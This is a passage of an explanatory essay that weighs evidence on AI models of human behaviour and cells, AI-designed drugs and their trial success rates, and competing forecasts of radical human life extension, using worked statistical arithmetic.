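In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues further trained a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama on records from 160 psychology experiments. These contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, takes an experiment's instructions and a participant's earlier choices as input and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

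The researchers scored Centaur with the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better. A model that gives 90 per cent to the choice the person made scores 0.11, and one that gives 50 per cent scores 0.69. For people whose data it had not seen, Centaur averaged 0.44 (a typical probability of 64 per cent), while models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56 (57 per cent). Centaur also predicted well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or added an option.

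Critics accept that Centaur predicts well in many experiments but doubt that it simulates a mind. When Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its memory, it recalled 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had it complete whole experiments by itself, and its behaviour diverged from people's. In the original tests, Centaur had seen each participant's real earlier choices before predicting the next one, which kept its predictions accurate. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur still usually predicted choices better than the psychologists' models on the few tasks they tried. It had evidently learned patterns in sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one, that it could use without understanding the task.

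In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to predict particular individuals' responses. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart.

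People gave the same answer both times on 81 per cent of the questions, and the agents matched their first answers on 69 per cent. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline accuracy of 85 per cent, so an agent can score 85 per cent while getting nearly a third of the answers wrong. The adjustment is reasonable, because nobody should expect a model to predict people's answers better than people repeat them. Agents given only basic demographic details scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews closed about half of the remaining gap to 100 per cent. In economic games, the interviews brought no clear advantage.

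Later results were weaker. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built similar "digital twins" from people's answers to a long questionnaire and in 2025 tested them in 19 new studies. The twins' answers correlated with the people's at about 0.2 on average, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals.

Life outcomes are harder to predict than survey answers. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and about a twentieth for eviction, hardly more than a simple model that used four facts. The sample was too small to rule out much better predictions from larger datasets. Still, the results fit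 Landgrebe and Smith's view that people are hard to predict over long periods. Park's agents and Centaur show that software can predict some choices without a complete model of the person.

### The route AI took instead

Kurzweil in 2001 and Allen and Greaves in 2011 treated brain science as central to reaching human-level AI. AI companies borrowed some ideas from neuroscience, including the artificial neuron, but mostly built systems of their own design. By 2026 AI agents had ported Bun in 11 days, but nobody had a validated emulation of a worm with 302 neurons.

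Slow progress in understanding how the brain works has not held back AI capability so far, though this does not prove that current methods will reach human-level AI. If AI progress stalls on abilities such as judgement, brain data might help.

AI has also begun to help researchers model the brain and human behaviour. AI tracing is one of the main reasons connectomes have become cheaper, and both Centaur and Park's agents are language models whose success owes much to training on human writing. Neither improvement supplies the missing measurements of living tissue, which matter most for the medical uses Lanier and Kurzweil had in mind. To test a psychiatric drug in software, researchers need a model that includes the receptors the drug acts on, which language models lack and most connectomes do not record.

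## Testing claims about modelling cells and finding drugs

A drug that acts on the right receptor must still change what cells do, reach them without poisoning the patient, and relieve the disease. Researchers use a different kind of model for each step, and a good model of one step may not help with the next.

| Step | What researchers predict | How they check it | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
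| Molecular structure | A protein's shape, and how tightly another molecule binds to it | Laboratory measurements that the modellers have not seen | Missing data on moving proteins and unfamiliar molecules |
| Cell response | Which genes become more or less active after a genetic change or a drug | Experiments withheld from the model | Missing and noisy data, especially on differences between cell types |
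| Candidate drug | Whether the body absorbs a compound, how it breaks it down and whether the compound is toxic | Withheld compounds, then animals | Slow and costly experiments |
| Human trial | Whether patients benefit, and at what risk | Random comparison with a placebo or another treatment | Slow experiments and the complexity of disease |

AlphaFold 2 made the first step much easier for single proteins, and AI can now also help design molecules that bind to them. In AIntibody, a blinded competition, the organisers made and tested 511 antibodies that 29 organisations had designed or selected with AI. One winner, Aureka (2026), reports that its best antibody bound to a coronavirus protein about 2,000 times as tightly as the antibody it started from. That protein is among the most studied in the world, so AI may do less well on an unfamiliar one. Tight binding also doesn't help if the protein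 has little to do with the disease.

### What a virtual cell predicts

A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict how a living cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. Most current versions predict gene expression, the activity of each gene, rather than simulate the cell's chemistry. Biologists measure a gene's expression by counting the RNA molecules the cell makes from it. To collect examples, they use forms of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down in many cells, then measure the RNA in each cell. The model takes the gene activity of untreated cells and the name of the altered gene, and predicts the new activity of thousands of genes.

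Many of these programs are foundation models, which developers first train on a large, general dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. The developers hoped that a model would learn how genes depend on one another from data on millions of untreated cells, much as a language model learns grammar from ordinary text.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models against very simple rules. Their first test used a leukaemia cell line in which biologists had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on data from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this test with five random divisions of the data.

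One simple rule predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added the separate effects of the two genes:

level with A and B = level with A + level with B − level in untreated cells

If a gene's level is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A activated and 5.5 with B, the additive rule predicts 6.5 for the pair. To measure error, the researchers squared the difference between prediction and experiment for each of the 1,000 most active genes, added the squares and took the square root of the sum. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. Other scores gave the same overall result, including those that covered only the genes that had changed most.

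The additive rule cannot predict interactions, in which two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the example, a level well above 6.5 would be a synergistic interaction, and one between 5 and 6.5 would be a buffering one. Sophisticated models should have an advantage with this sort of complexity. The experiments contained 5,035 clear interactions out of 124,000 possible ones, or about 4 per cent. None of the models identified them better than the no-change rule did. The models rarely predicted synergy, and when they did, they were rarely correct.

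The second test involved genes whose alteration was not in the models' training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a rule that always predicted the average response in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on data from the same kind of experiment in another cell line. Training on untreated cells helped only slightly. Untreated cells show which genes are active together but give little evidence about which gene controls which, so the models may have failed more because of missing experimental data than because of any limit on what software can represent.

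### How a better model can get a worse score

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory-grown cells, but others reached similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reported that a simple method beat the leading deep-learning models.

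The main reply is that the scores can penalize a model that correctly predicts which genes change. Suppose that altering one gene raises 30 others by one unit each and leaves 970 unchanged. A rule that predicts no change has an error of √30, or about 5.5. A model that predicts all 30 increases, but is off by 0.2 on each of the 1,000 genes, has an error of √40, or about 6.3. The model scores worse even though it identifies the changes a biologist wants to know about. If the score covers only the 30 genes that changed, the model's error falls to about 1.1, while the rule's error stays at about 5.5.

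The 2025 preprint "Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics" argued for the claim in its title. But an uninformative baseline, such as the average response, is easier to beat than the additive rule, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored the most-changed genes. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concluded that the question was still open and recommended choosing scores to suit the intended use.

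### Two virtual cell contests

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest based on new experiments, so teams cannot look up the answers. For the first contest, in 2025, its biologists reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and gave the teams some of the results to train their models on. Three scores measured whether a team could tell the effects of different genes apart, identify the genes that changed, and predict every gene's level with a small average error.

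Almost all models did worse than the baseline on the last of the three scores, according to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. There was no penalty for falling below the baseline, so the best teams concentrated on the other two scores. One team showed that exaggerating every predicted change could improve the first score. The winners, from BioMap Research, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in earlier experiments.

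The organisers used six scores for the second contest and made the task harder. The Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in cell lines where they had seen no altered genes. Biologists need such predictions because many kinds of human cell are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the sequencing company Illumina won with a combined score of 0.44 and two independent researchers came second with 0.33. Illumina (2026) credits its own collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up spent much of their effort making public data from 128 studies comparable. The leading teams started from the effect of turning down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted it for the new cell line. They could usually do this because public data on one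 common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The third-placed team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells but also relied on earlier experiments.

According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis found that the models made different cell lines respond too similarly to the same genetic change. On a scale where 1 means identical, real responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the leading models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Turning down one gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, said that the models did not yet add much to real measurements from another cell line. They had learned what cells have in common better than what makes them different, which is a serious weakness in drug discovery because a cancer drug, for example, has to harm tumour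 cells more than healthy ones.

A newer model, CellGemma, predicts how each response differs from the average one. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe this language model, trained on more than 564 million cells, in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They allowed for disagreement between repeated experiments, much as Park and colleagues allowed for people changing their survey answers. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal across 32 tests, compared with 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar scope. These are the developers' own figures, but they are evidence against the claim that deep learning cannot beat simple averages.

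Cell models are hard to build because good measurements are scarce, and noise may limit further progress. Cellular Intelligence, a company that develops cell models, points out that many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, so adding measurements of the same quality from more cells may not be enough. Biologists need models because cells are too complex for them to measure every case. With about 20,000 genes, there are nearly 200 million pairs to alter in each type of cell.

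### From cell response to candidate drug

Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to look for compounds that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. The model screened 15,000 compounds, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of the compounds it selected worked, including some absent from its training data. The effects varied between cell lines. These tests are better evidence of usefulness than a contest score, because the researchers made the predictions before anyone had done the experiments.

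A compound that works in a dish also needs suitable properties in the body. Inductive (2026) won a blind contest to predict how strongly 750 compounds blocked four enzymes that break down many medicines. A drug that blocks these enzymes can be dangerous in combination with another. The company's announcement gives its rank among more than 270 participants but not the size of its errors, so it does not show whether chemists could skip the laboratory test. Inductive's co-founder Ben Birnbaum calls data the bottleneck, because chemists may need weeks or months to produce the measurements.

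### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, spelling Moore's name backwards because drug research had moved in the opposite direction from computing. This decline is the clearest historical evidence for Lanier's view that better computers would not by themselves produce better medicine.

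Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

- A new drug has to improve on all the successful old ones, many of which are now cheap. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators become more cautious after each safety failure and seldom relax the rules later.
- Companies responded to competition by adding staff and spending, often without much to show for it.
- Researchers overestimated how much they would gain from basic biology and from testing huge numbers of compounds automatically.

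In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley added another explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, which is that drug companies lack tests that predict what happens in patients. Suppose that a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score, and that test scores have a correlation of r with the compounds' real value. If both follow a bell curve, the expected value of the chosen compound, in standard deviations above average, is:

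r × (expected highest of N random draws)

The expected highest draw is about 3.24 for 1,000 compounds and 3.85 for 10,000. If r is 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the expected value from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising r to 0.5 with only 1,000 compounds gives 1.62, so a slightly better test helps more than testing ten times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley suggested that the most predictive tests had fallen out of use after they led to good drugs, leaving researchers with poor tests for the diseases that remained.

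They also criticised the claim that earlier researchers had already found the easiest drugs. That explanation for the fall in research productivity is circular if the fall is the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find.

The trend has not held. Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010 and that productivity had begun to rise. They attributed this to better information about which biological targets matter, more work on rare diseases and more flexible regulators. A rough calculation supports them. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. If productivity had kept halving every nine years, spending would have risen about sevenfold after inflation over that period, but it rose far less. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*,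 a review from 2026, still describes a halving every nine years since 1950. Productivity remains far below its 1950s level, and counting approvals gives a drug for a few hundred patients the same weight as one for millions.

### What a 10 per cent chance of approval implies

About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in a small number of people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group. From 2006 to 2015, according to the trade association BIO and its partners, 63.2 per cent of drugs passed phase 1, 30.7 per cent of those passed phase 2, and 58.1 per cent of those passed phase 3. Regulators approved 85.3 per cent of the resulting applications. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall approval rate of 9.6 per cent.

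| Change | Approvals per 1,000 candidates | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 success rises by 10 percentage points | 111 | 1.2 |
| Phase 2 success rises by 10 points | 127 | 1.3 |
| Phase 3 success rises by 10 points | 113 | 1.2 |
| Every candidate passes phase 1 | 152 | 1.6 |
| Every candidate passes phase 2 | 313 | 3.3 |
| Every candidate passes phase 3 | 166 | 1.7 |

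The table assumes that the extra drugs passing one phase do as well as the others in later phases. That would not hold if companies merely lowered the standard for phase 2, because more drugs would then fail in phase 3. Phase 2 has the most room for improvement because most drugs first have to show there that they work against the disease. Perfect safety prediction could not raise the yield by much more than half if it affected only phase 1.

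Optimists hope models can remove failures before trials begin. If 10 of 100 candidates would eventually win approval, a model that rejected half of the 90 failures and one of the 10 successes would leave 45 failures and nine successes. The success rate would rise from 10 to about 17 per cent, and a company would test six candidates per approved drug instead of ten. The savings could be large, since *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75 per cent of development costs to failures. A model that designed candidates ten times faster but chose them no better would leave the success rate unchanged.

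### Drugs designed with AI

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first broad count of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials. Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded (88 per cent). Of the 10 that had completed phase 2, 4 succeeded (40 per cent). Because the samples are small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 68 to 97 per cent for phase 1 and 12 to 74 per cent for phase 2.

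The phase 1 result suggests an improvement, which is plausible because chemists can use models to avoid compounds with poor safety or absorption. However, many of these drugs acted on familiar targets, which may also have made them more likely to succeed. The phase 2 result does not show whether AI is better at finding drugs that work. Distinguishing a true success rate of 40 per cent from one of 30 per cent would take about 170 completed phase 2 programmes. If both observed rates were right and success rates in later phases stayed the same, about 17 per cent of candidates would win approval.

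Rentosertib is the best-known test of using AI both to choose a target and to design a drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks the protein. The company says this took about 18 months. In the phase 2a trial, published in 2025, 71 patients in China received either rentosertib, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks.

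The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects or other medical problems occurred in 72 to 83 per cent of the patients on rentosertib and 71 per cent of those on the placebo, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest single dose (95 per cent interval +10.9 to +185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo (−116.1 to +75.6).

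The difference between those two averages is about 119 millilitres. Combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −11 to 248, so the trial did not rule out a difference of zero. The highest dose also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect. The result justifies a larger and longer trial but does not establish that the drug works.

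Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed it with physics-based simulation and machine learning, and the drug company Takeda later bought it. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and that the company planned to apply for approval. People disagree about whether physics-based design counts as AI. AI did not discover the drug's target, a protein called TYK2, and in 2022 regulators had already approved another psoriasis drug that acts on it. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but not that they can work out which protein to target.

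Other candidates have failed at that harder task. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 showed no benefit over a placebo in a phase 2a trial in 2023. In 2025 Recursion stopped developing REC-994 for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. It had picked out the drug by analysing images of cells. In *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials*, the Yale bioinformatician Mark Gerstein said researchers had been less successful at discovering drugs with AI than they had hoped.

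### How much must researchers learn from people?

Sceptics argue that cells in a dish and laboratory animals lack features that matter in people. In 2006 six volunteers in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and all six suffered organ failure. Scientists later found that some human immune cells carry the antibody's target while the equivalent monkey cells do not. No amount of computing applied to the monkey data could have revealed this difference. But researchers also reproduced the dangerous reaction with human cells in the laboratory, so they could have discovered it without giving the drug to a person.

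Human genetics offers another way to do this. Some people are born with a variant that makes a protein more or less active, and their health is evidence of what a drug with the same effect would do. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as drugs without it. Better prediction can therefore reduce the failures that matter most. It relies on data from people, as the sceptics would expect, but those data need not come from trials of each new drug.

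Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients. That is 400 patients per group for a weak drug (d = 0.2) and 25 for a strong one (d = 0.8). More effective drugs could therefore shorten recruitment, which is often a large part of the delay.

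A stronger drug does not always shorten the wait for the outcome. Companies often measure something that changes sooner instead, but the substitute can mislead them. Doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. When a large US trial tested two of these drugs in the late 1980s, patients taking them died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, and researchers learned that the theory was wrong only by counting deaths. For a treatment meant to prevent disease or slow ageing over decades, collecting that kind of evidence could take most of a researcher's career.

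## Testing claims about lengthening human life

Forecasts of much longer lives face this delay in its worst form. They also use "lifespan" for several different quantities:

- Life expectancy is the average age at death implied by a given set of death rates. As ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* explains, the usual figure assumes that a baby will face this year's death rates for the rest of its life. Demographers call this period life expectancy. Cohort life expectancy follows the people born in one year, so it is complete only when nearly all of them have died.
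- Maximum lifespan is the longest life anyone has reached. The verified record is 122 years, set by Jeanne Calment, according to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*.
- Healthy life expectancy, a measure from the World Health Organization, is the average number of years that people live in full health.

Life expectancy can rise a long way without the maximum lifespan rising, because doctors can help many more people reach 100 without anyone living past 122. *Why Some People Live Past 100* reports that Italy had 23,548 people aged 100 or over at the start of 2025, but only about 20 known to be 110 or over. If half of a group that size died every year for ten years, about 23 people would remain.

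### Death risk doubles every eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age. If t is age in years, the death rate is:

death rate = α × e^(βt)

Here α sets the general level of risk and β sets how fast it rises. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this curve to American men in 2010–2019, with α at about 0.000058 and β at about 0.085. With these values, the risk doubles every 8.2 years, from about 0.17 per cent a year at age 40 to about 5 per cent at 80. Half of the men would die by age 81.5.

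If medicine halved the risk of death at every age, an 80-year-old would have the risk that a 72-year-old has now, and the median age at death would rise by 8.2 years, to 89.6. A second halving would add another 8.2 years. Doubling today's median, to 163, would take ten halvings in total, which means cutting the risk from every cause of death at every age about 1,000-fold.

Slower ageing has a much larger effect. If β were half as large and α stayed the same, an 80-year-old would have the risk of today's 40-year-old, and the median age at death would be about 147. A treatment that halved β only from age 50 onwards would add less, raising the median for people who had reached 50 from 82 to about 100.

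The curve is less certain at the oldest ages. Death rates after 80 often appear to rise more slowly than Gompertz's law predicts, but *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* argues that faulty records cause much of the difference.

The same arithmetic explains why curing a major disease adds so little to life expectancy. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* gives Americans a 31 per cent lifetime chance of dying of heart disease, but estimates that eliminating it would add just under four years. Cutting the risk of death by 31 per cent at every age shifts the Gompertz curve by 4.4 years, which is close to that estimate. For Japan in 1995, *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* gives a gain of 3.84 years for men and 2.76 for women if nobody died of cancer.

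People who escape one disease of old age soon face the others. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* finds that in 2020 death rates from cardiovascular disease and from cancer each rose by about 10 per cent with each year of age. Ending both heart disease and cancer, which together accounted for 53 per cent of American deaths, would raise the age at which people reach a given risk of death by about nine years.

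### Olshansky's evidence for a limit

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing populations at the University of Illinois Chicago, called it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would exceed 85. He and three colleagues returned to the question in "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" (2024). They defined radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, the pace of much of the twentieth century. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest.

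Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong. ABC News reports that the average improvement fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s. Across the places studied, 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born in 2019 could expect to reach 100. The researchers expect these shares to stay below 15 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men in most countries unless something slows ageing. Hong Kong's shares were already 12.8 and 4.4 per cent, so the forecast could fail there first.

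Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that eliminating every death before age 50 would add at most 1.5 years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 88 to 89 for women would require a 20.3 per cent cut in death rates, and raising it from 82 to 83 for men would require a 9.5 per cent cut, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the website Lifespan.io. The Gompertz curve above gives about 8 per cent for one extra year, which is close to the figure for men but far below the figure for women. The women's figure must depend on something the simple curve leaves out. The starting values of 88 and 82 average 85, so one more year for each sex would raise the average above the limit Olshansky proposed in 1990.

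Limits of this kind have a poor record. In 2002, the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that limits proposed between 1928 and 1990 were exceeded, on average, five years later (as cited in World Economic Forum, 2021). Olshansky's limit has lasted much longer.

### What slowed the gains

A slowdown in life expectancy gains could mean that people are nearing a biological limit, but other causes would produce the same national averages. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. If a biological limit were responsible, the regions with the longest lives should have slowed first, but the regions with shorter lives did.

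| Days of life expectancy gained per year | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the highest life expectancy | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth of regions | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Bottom tenth of regions | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Much of the slowdown in life expectancy gains was associated with deaths between ages 55 and 74, well below any plausible maximum lifespan. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* links the slowdown to slower progress in reducing heart disease, cancer, cholesterol and blood pressure, and finds that Norway avoided it. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* points to austerity and inequality. These explanations weaken the case for a limit near present ages, but they don't support radical life extension. Even in the leading region, men gained 96 days, less than the 110 days (0.3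 years) that radical life extension requires.

Gains in life expectancy by year of birth are also slowing, for a simpler reason. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. In the forecasts, that pace falls by 37 to 50 per cent or slightly more, and no group lives to 100 on average. In Switzerland, smaller falls in deaths among children under five account for 54 per cent of the slowdown, while changes among people over 60 account for only 5 per cent. So few young children now die that almost no deaths at that age are left to prevent.

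Some of the six methods had underestimated how long earlier generations would live, one of them by more than two years on average. But Andrade and colleagues still found a clear slowdown when they doubled the forecast rate of improvement at every age.

Critics of Olshansky's paper mostly accept its data but reject its title. William Mair, a biologist of ageing quoted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), agrees that medicine has not slowed ageing, but adds that nobody had put into practice a strategy for doing so. Past data therefore cannot show whether such a strategy would work. Aubrey de Grey, a longevity researcher, told Lifespan.io that the paper gives no grounds for calling breakthroughs implausible. The paper says that its limits "are not brick walls for longevity". It supports a conditional forecast about medicine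 that treats one disease at a time, which is consistent with the Gompertz arithmetic.

### Longevity escape velocity

De Grey (2004) had set out the optimists' central idea twenty years earlier in *Escape Velocity*, starting from the fact that the risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, a person's risk would stay the same as they aged. If the cuts were larger, their remaining life expectancy would grow with time. In the notation above, if death rates at every age fall at a rate δ, an individual's risk grows at the rate β − δ and stops growing when δ equals β.

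People would still die after reaching escape velocity, and it would help the young most. On the curve for American men, a 60-year-old has a yearly risk of death of about 1 per cent. If that risk stayed the same, he would live another 105 years on average. An 80-year-old whose risk stayed at 5 per cent would live another 19 years on average.

A single 10 per cent cut in death rates would achieve little, but 20 years of such annual cuts would lower them by 88 per cent, and 50 years by 99.5 per cent. De Grey thought that successive generations of treatment could sustain these cuts. A first set that added 30 per cent to healthy life would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop a second set. The argument depends on the second set arriving in time. De Grey expected that it would, because his proposed treatments would repair seven kinds of accumulated damage, and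 he thought engineers could keep improving the repairs without new conceptual breakthroughs.

His first milestone was to take mice of a long-lived strain that had reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left. He gave this a high probability of happening within ten years if the work received perhaps $100 million a year, and he expected the announcement to cause "pandemonium". No such announcement had come by the end of 2014, but the forecast is hard to score because it depended on funding. He estimated that treatments for people would take at least 25 years, which means 2029 at the earliest, and possibly 100.

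In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that people who look after their health already get back up to four months of life expectancy for each year they live. He expected this gain to reach a full year sometime between 2029 and 2035, as AI simulates biology and tests billions of molecules. Rising from four months to twelve would require the gain to double about every three years to meet the earlier date, or every seven to meet the later one. He gave no data for the four months. In the long-lived populations that Olshansky studied, life expectancy rose by less than two months a year in the 2010s, and the gain was shrinking. People who look after their health may gain more than average, but Kurzweil's forecast also requires their gain to grow.

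One of Kurzweil's examples is Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he says the company designed in two days with AI's help. Approval of the Covid vaccines took about nine months, so designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 1 per cent.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei makes a more careful case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of biology's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.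 He therefore guesses that such an AI could make these discoveries ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

He lists five obstacles that more intelligence alone cannot remove: the speed of the physical world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, human constraints such as trial rules, and the laws of physics. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for earlier results, so he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. He expects AI to find ways round some obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

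Amodei's lifespan forecast is the weakest step in his argument. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". But the increase was 35 years, and adding another 35 would give 110. Record life expectancy for women also rose in a straight line, by about three months a year, or 25 years per century. Much of the past gain came from preventing child deaths, and that gain cannot be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would need different treatments, but trusts that science would find a way to continue the trend.

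His other evidence does not have this problem. He writes that drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a treatment could make a human do so.

The forecasts concern different quantities, and some will be testable long before others.

| Forecast | Quantity | Date | What would test it |
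|---|---|---|---|
| Olshansky and colleagues | Life expectancy; share reaching 100 | This century | Survival to 100 above 15% of women or 5% of men in most long-lived countries, without slower ageing |
| De Grey | Remaining life expectancy | Treatments in 2029–2104 | Treated middle-aged mice first; then death rates falling about 10% a year |
| Kurzweil | Remaining life expectancy of the health-conscious | 2029–2035 | Death rates in that group falling 8 to 10% a year at every age |
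| Amodei | Lifespan of 150 | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" | Death risk that rises about half as fast with age |

Statisticians could test Kurzweil's claim without waiting for someone to reach 150. If 100,000 men aged 70 had reached longevity escape velocity, their yearly deaths would stay near 2,200 instead of rising by about 190 in the first year, and the difference would be visible almost at once. Amodei's prediction is harder to test because the period it covers starts only when people agree that powerful AI has arrived. He also warns that lifespan might double within that period without anyone knowing it yet.

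### Treatments that slow ageing in animals

Biologists can already slow ageing in some species. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing one gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that worms, flies and mice that eat 20 or 30 per cent fewer calories live longer and get diseases such as cancer later. These are effects on ageing itself, the kind that the Gompertz arithmetic shows is needed.

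Lifespan gains in short-lived animals may not carry over to people in proportion. De Grey himself argued that hunger extends life by roughly the same amount of time in long-lived species as in short-lived ones. An extra year would lengthen a mouse's three-year life by a third, but a human life by little more than 1 per cent. Evolution might have produced this pattern because an animal that slows its ageing in a famine only needs to outlast the famine.

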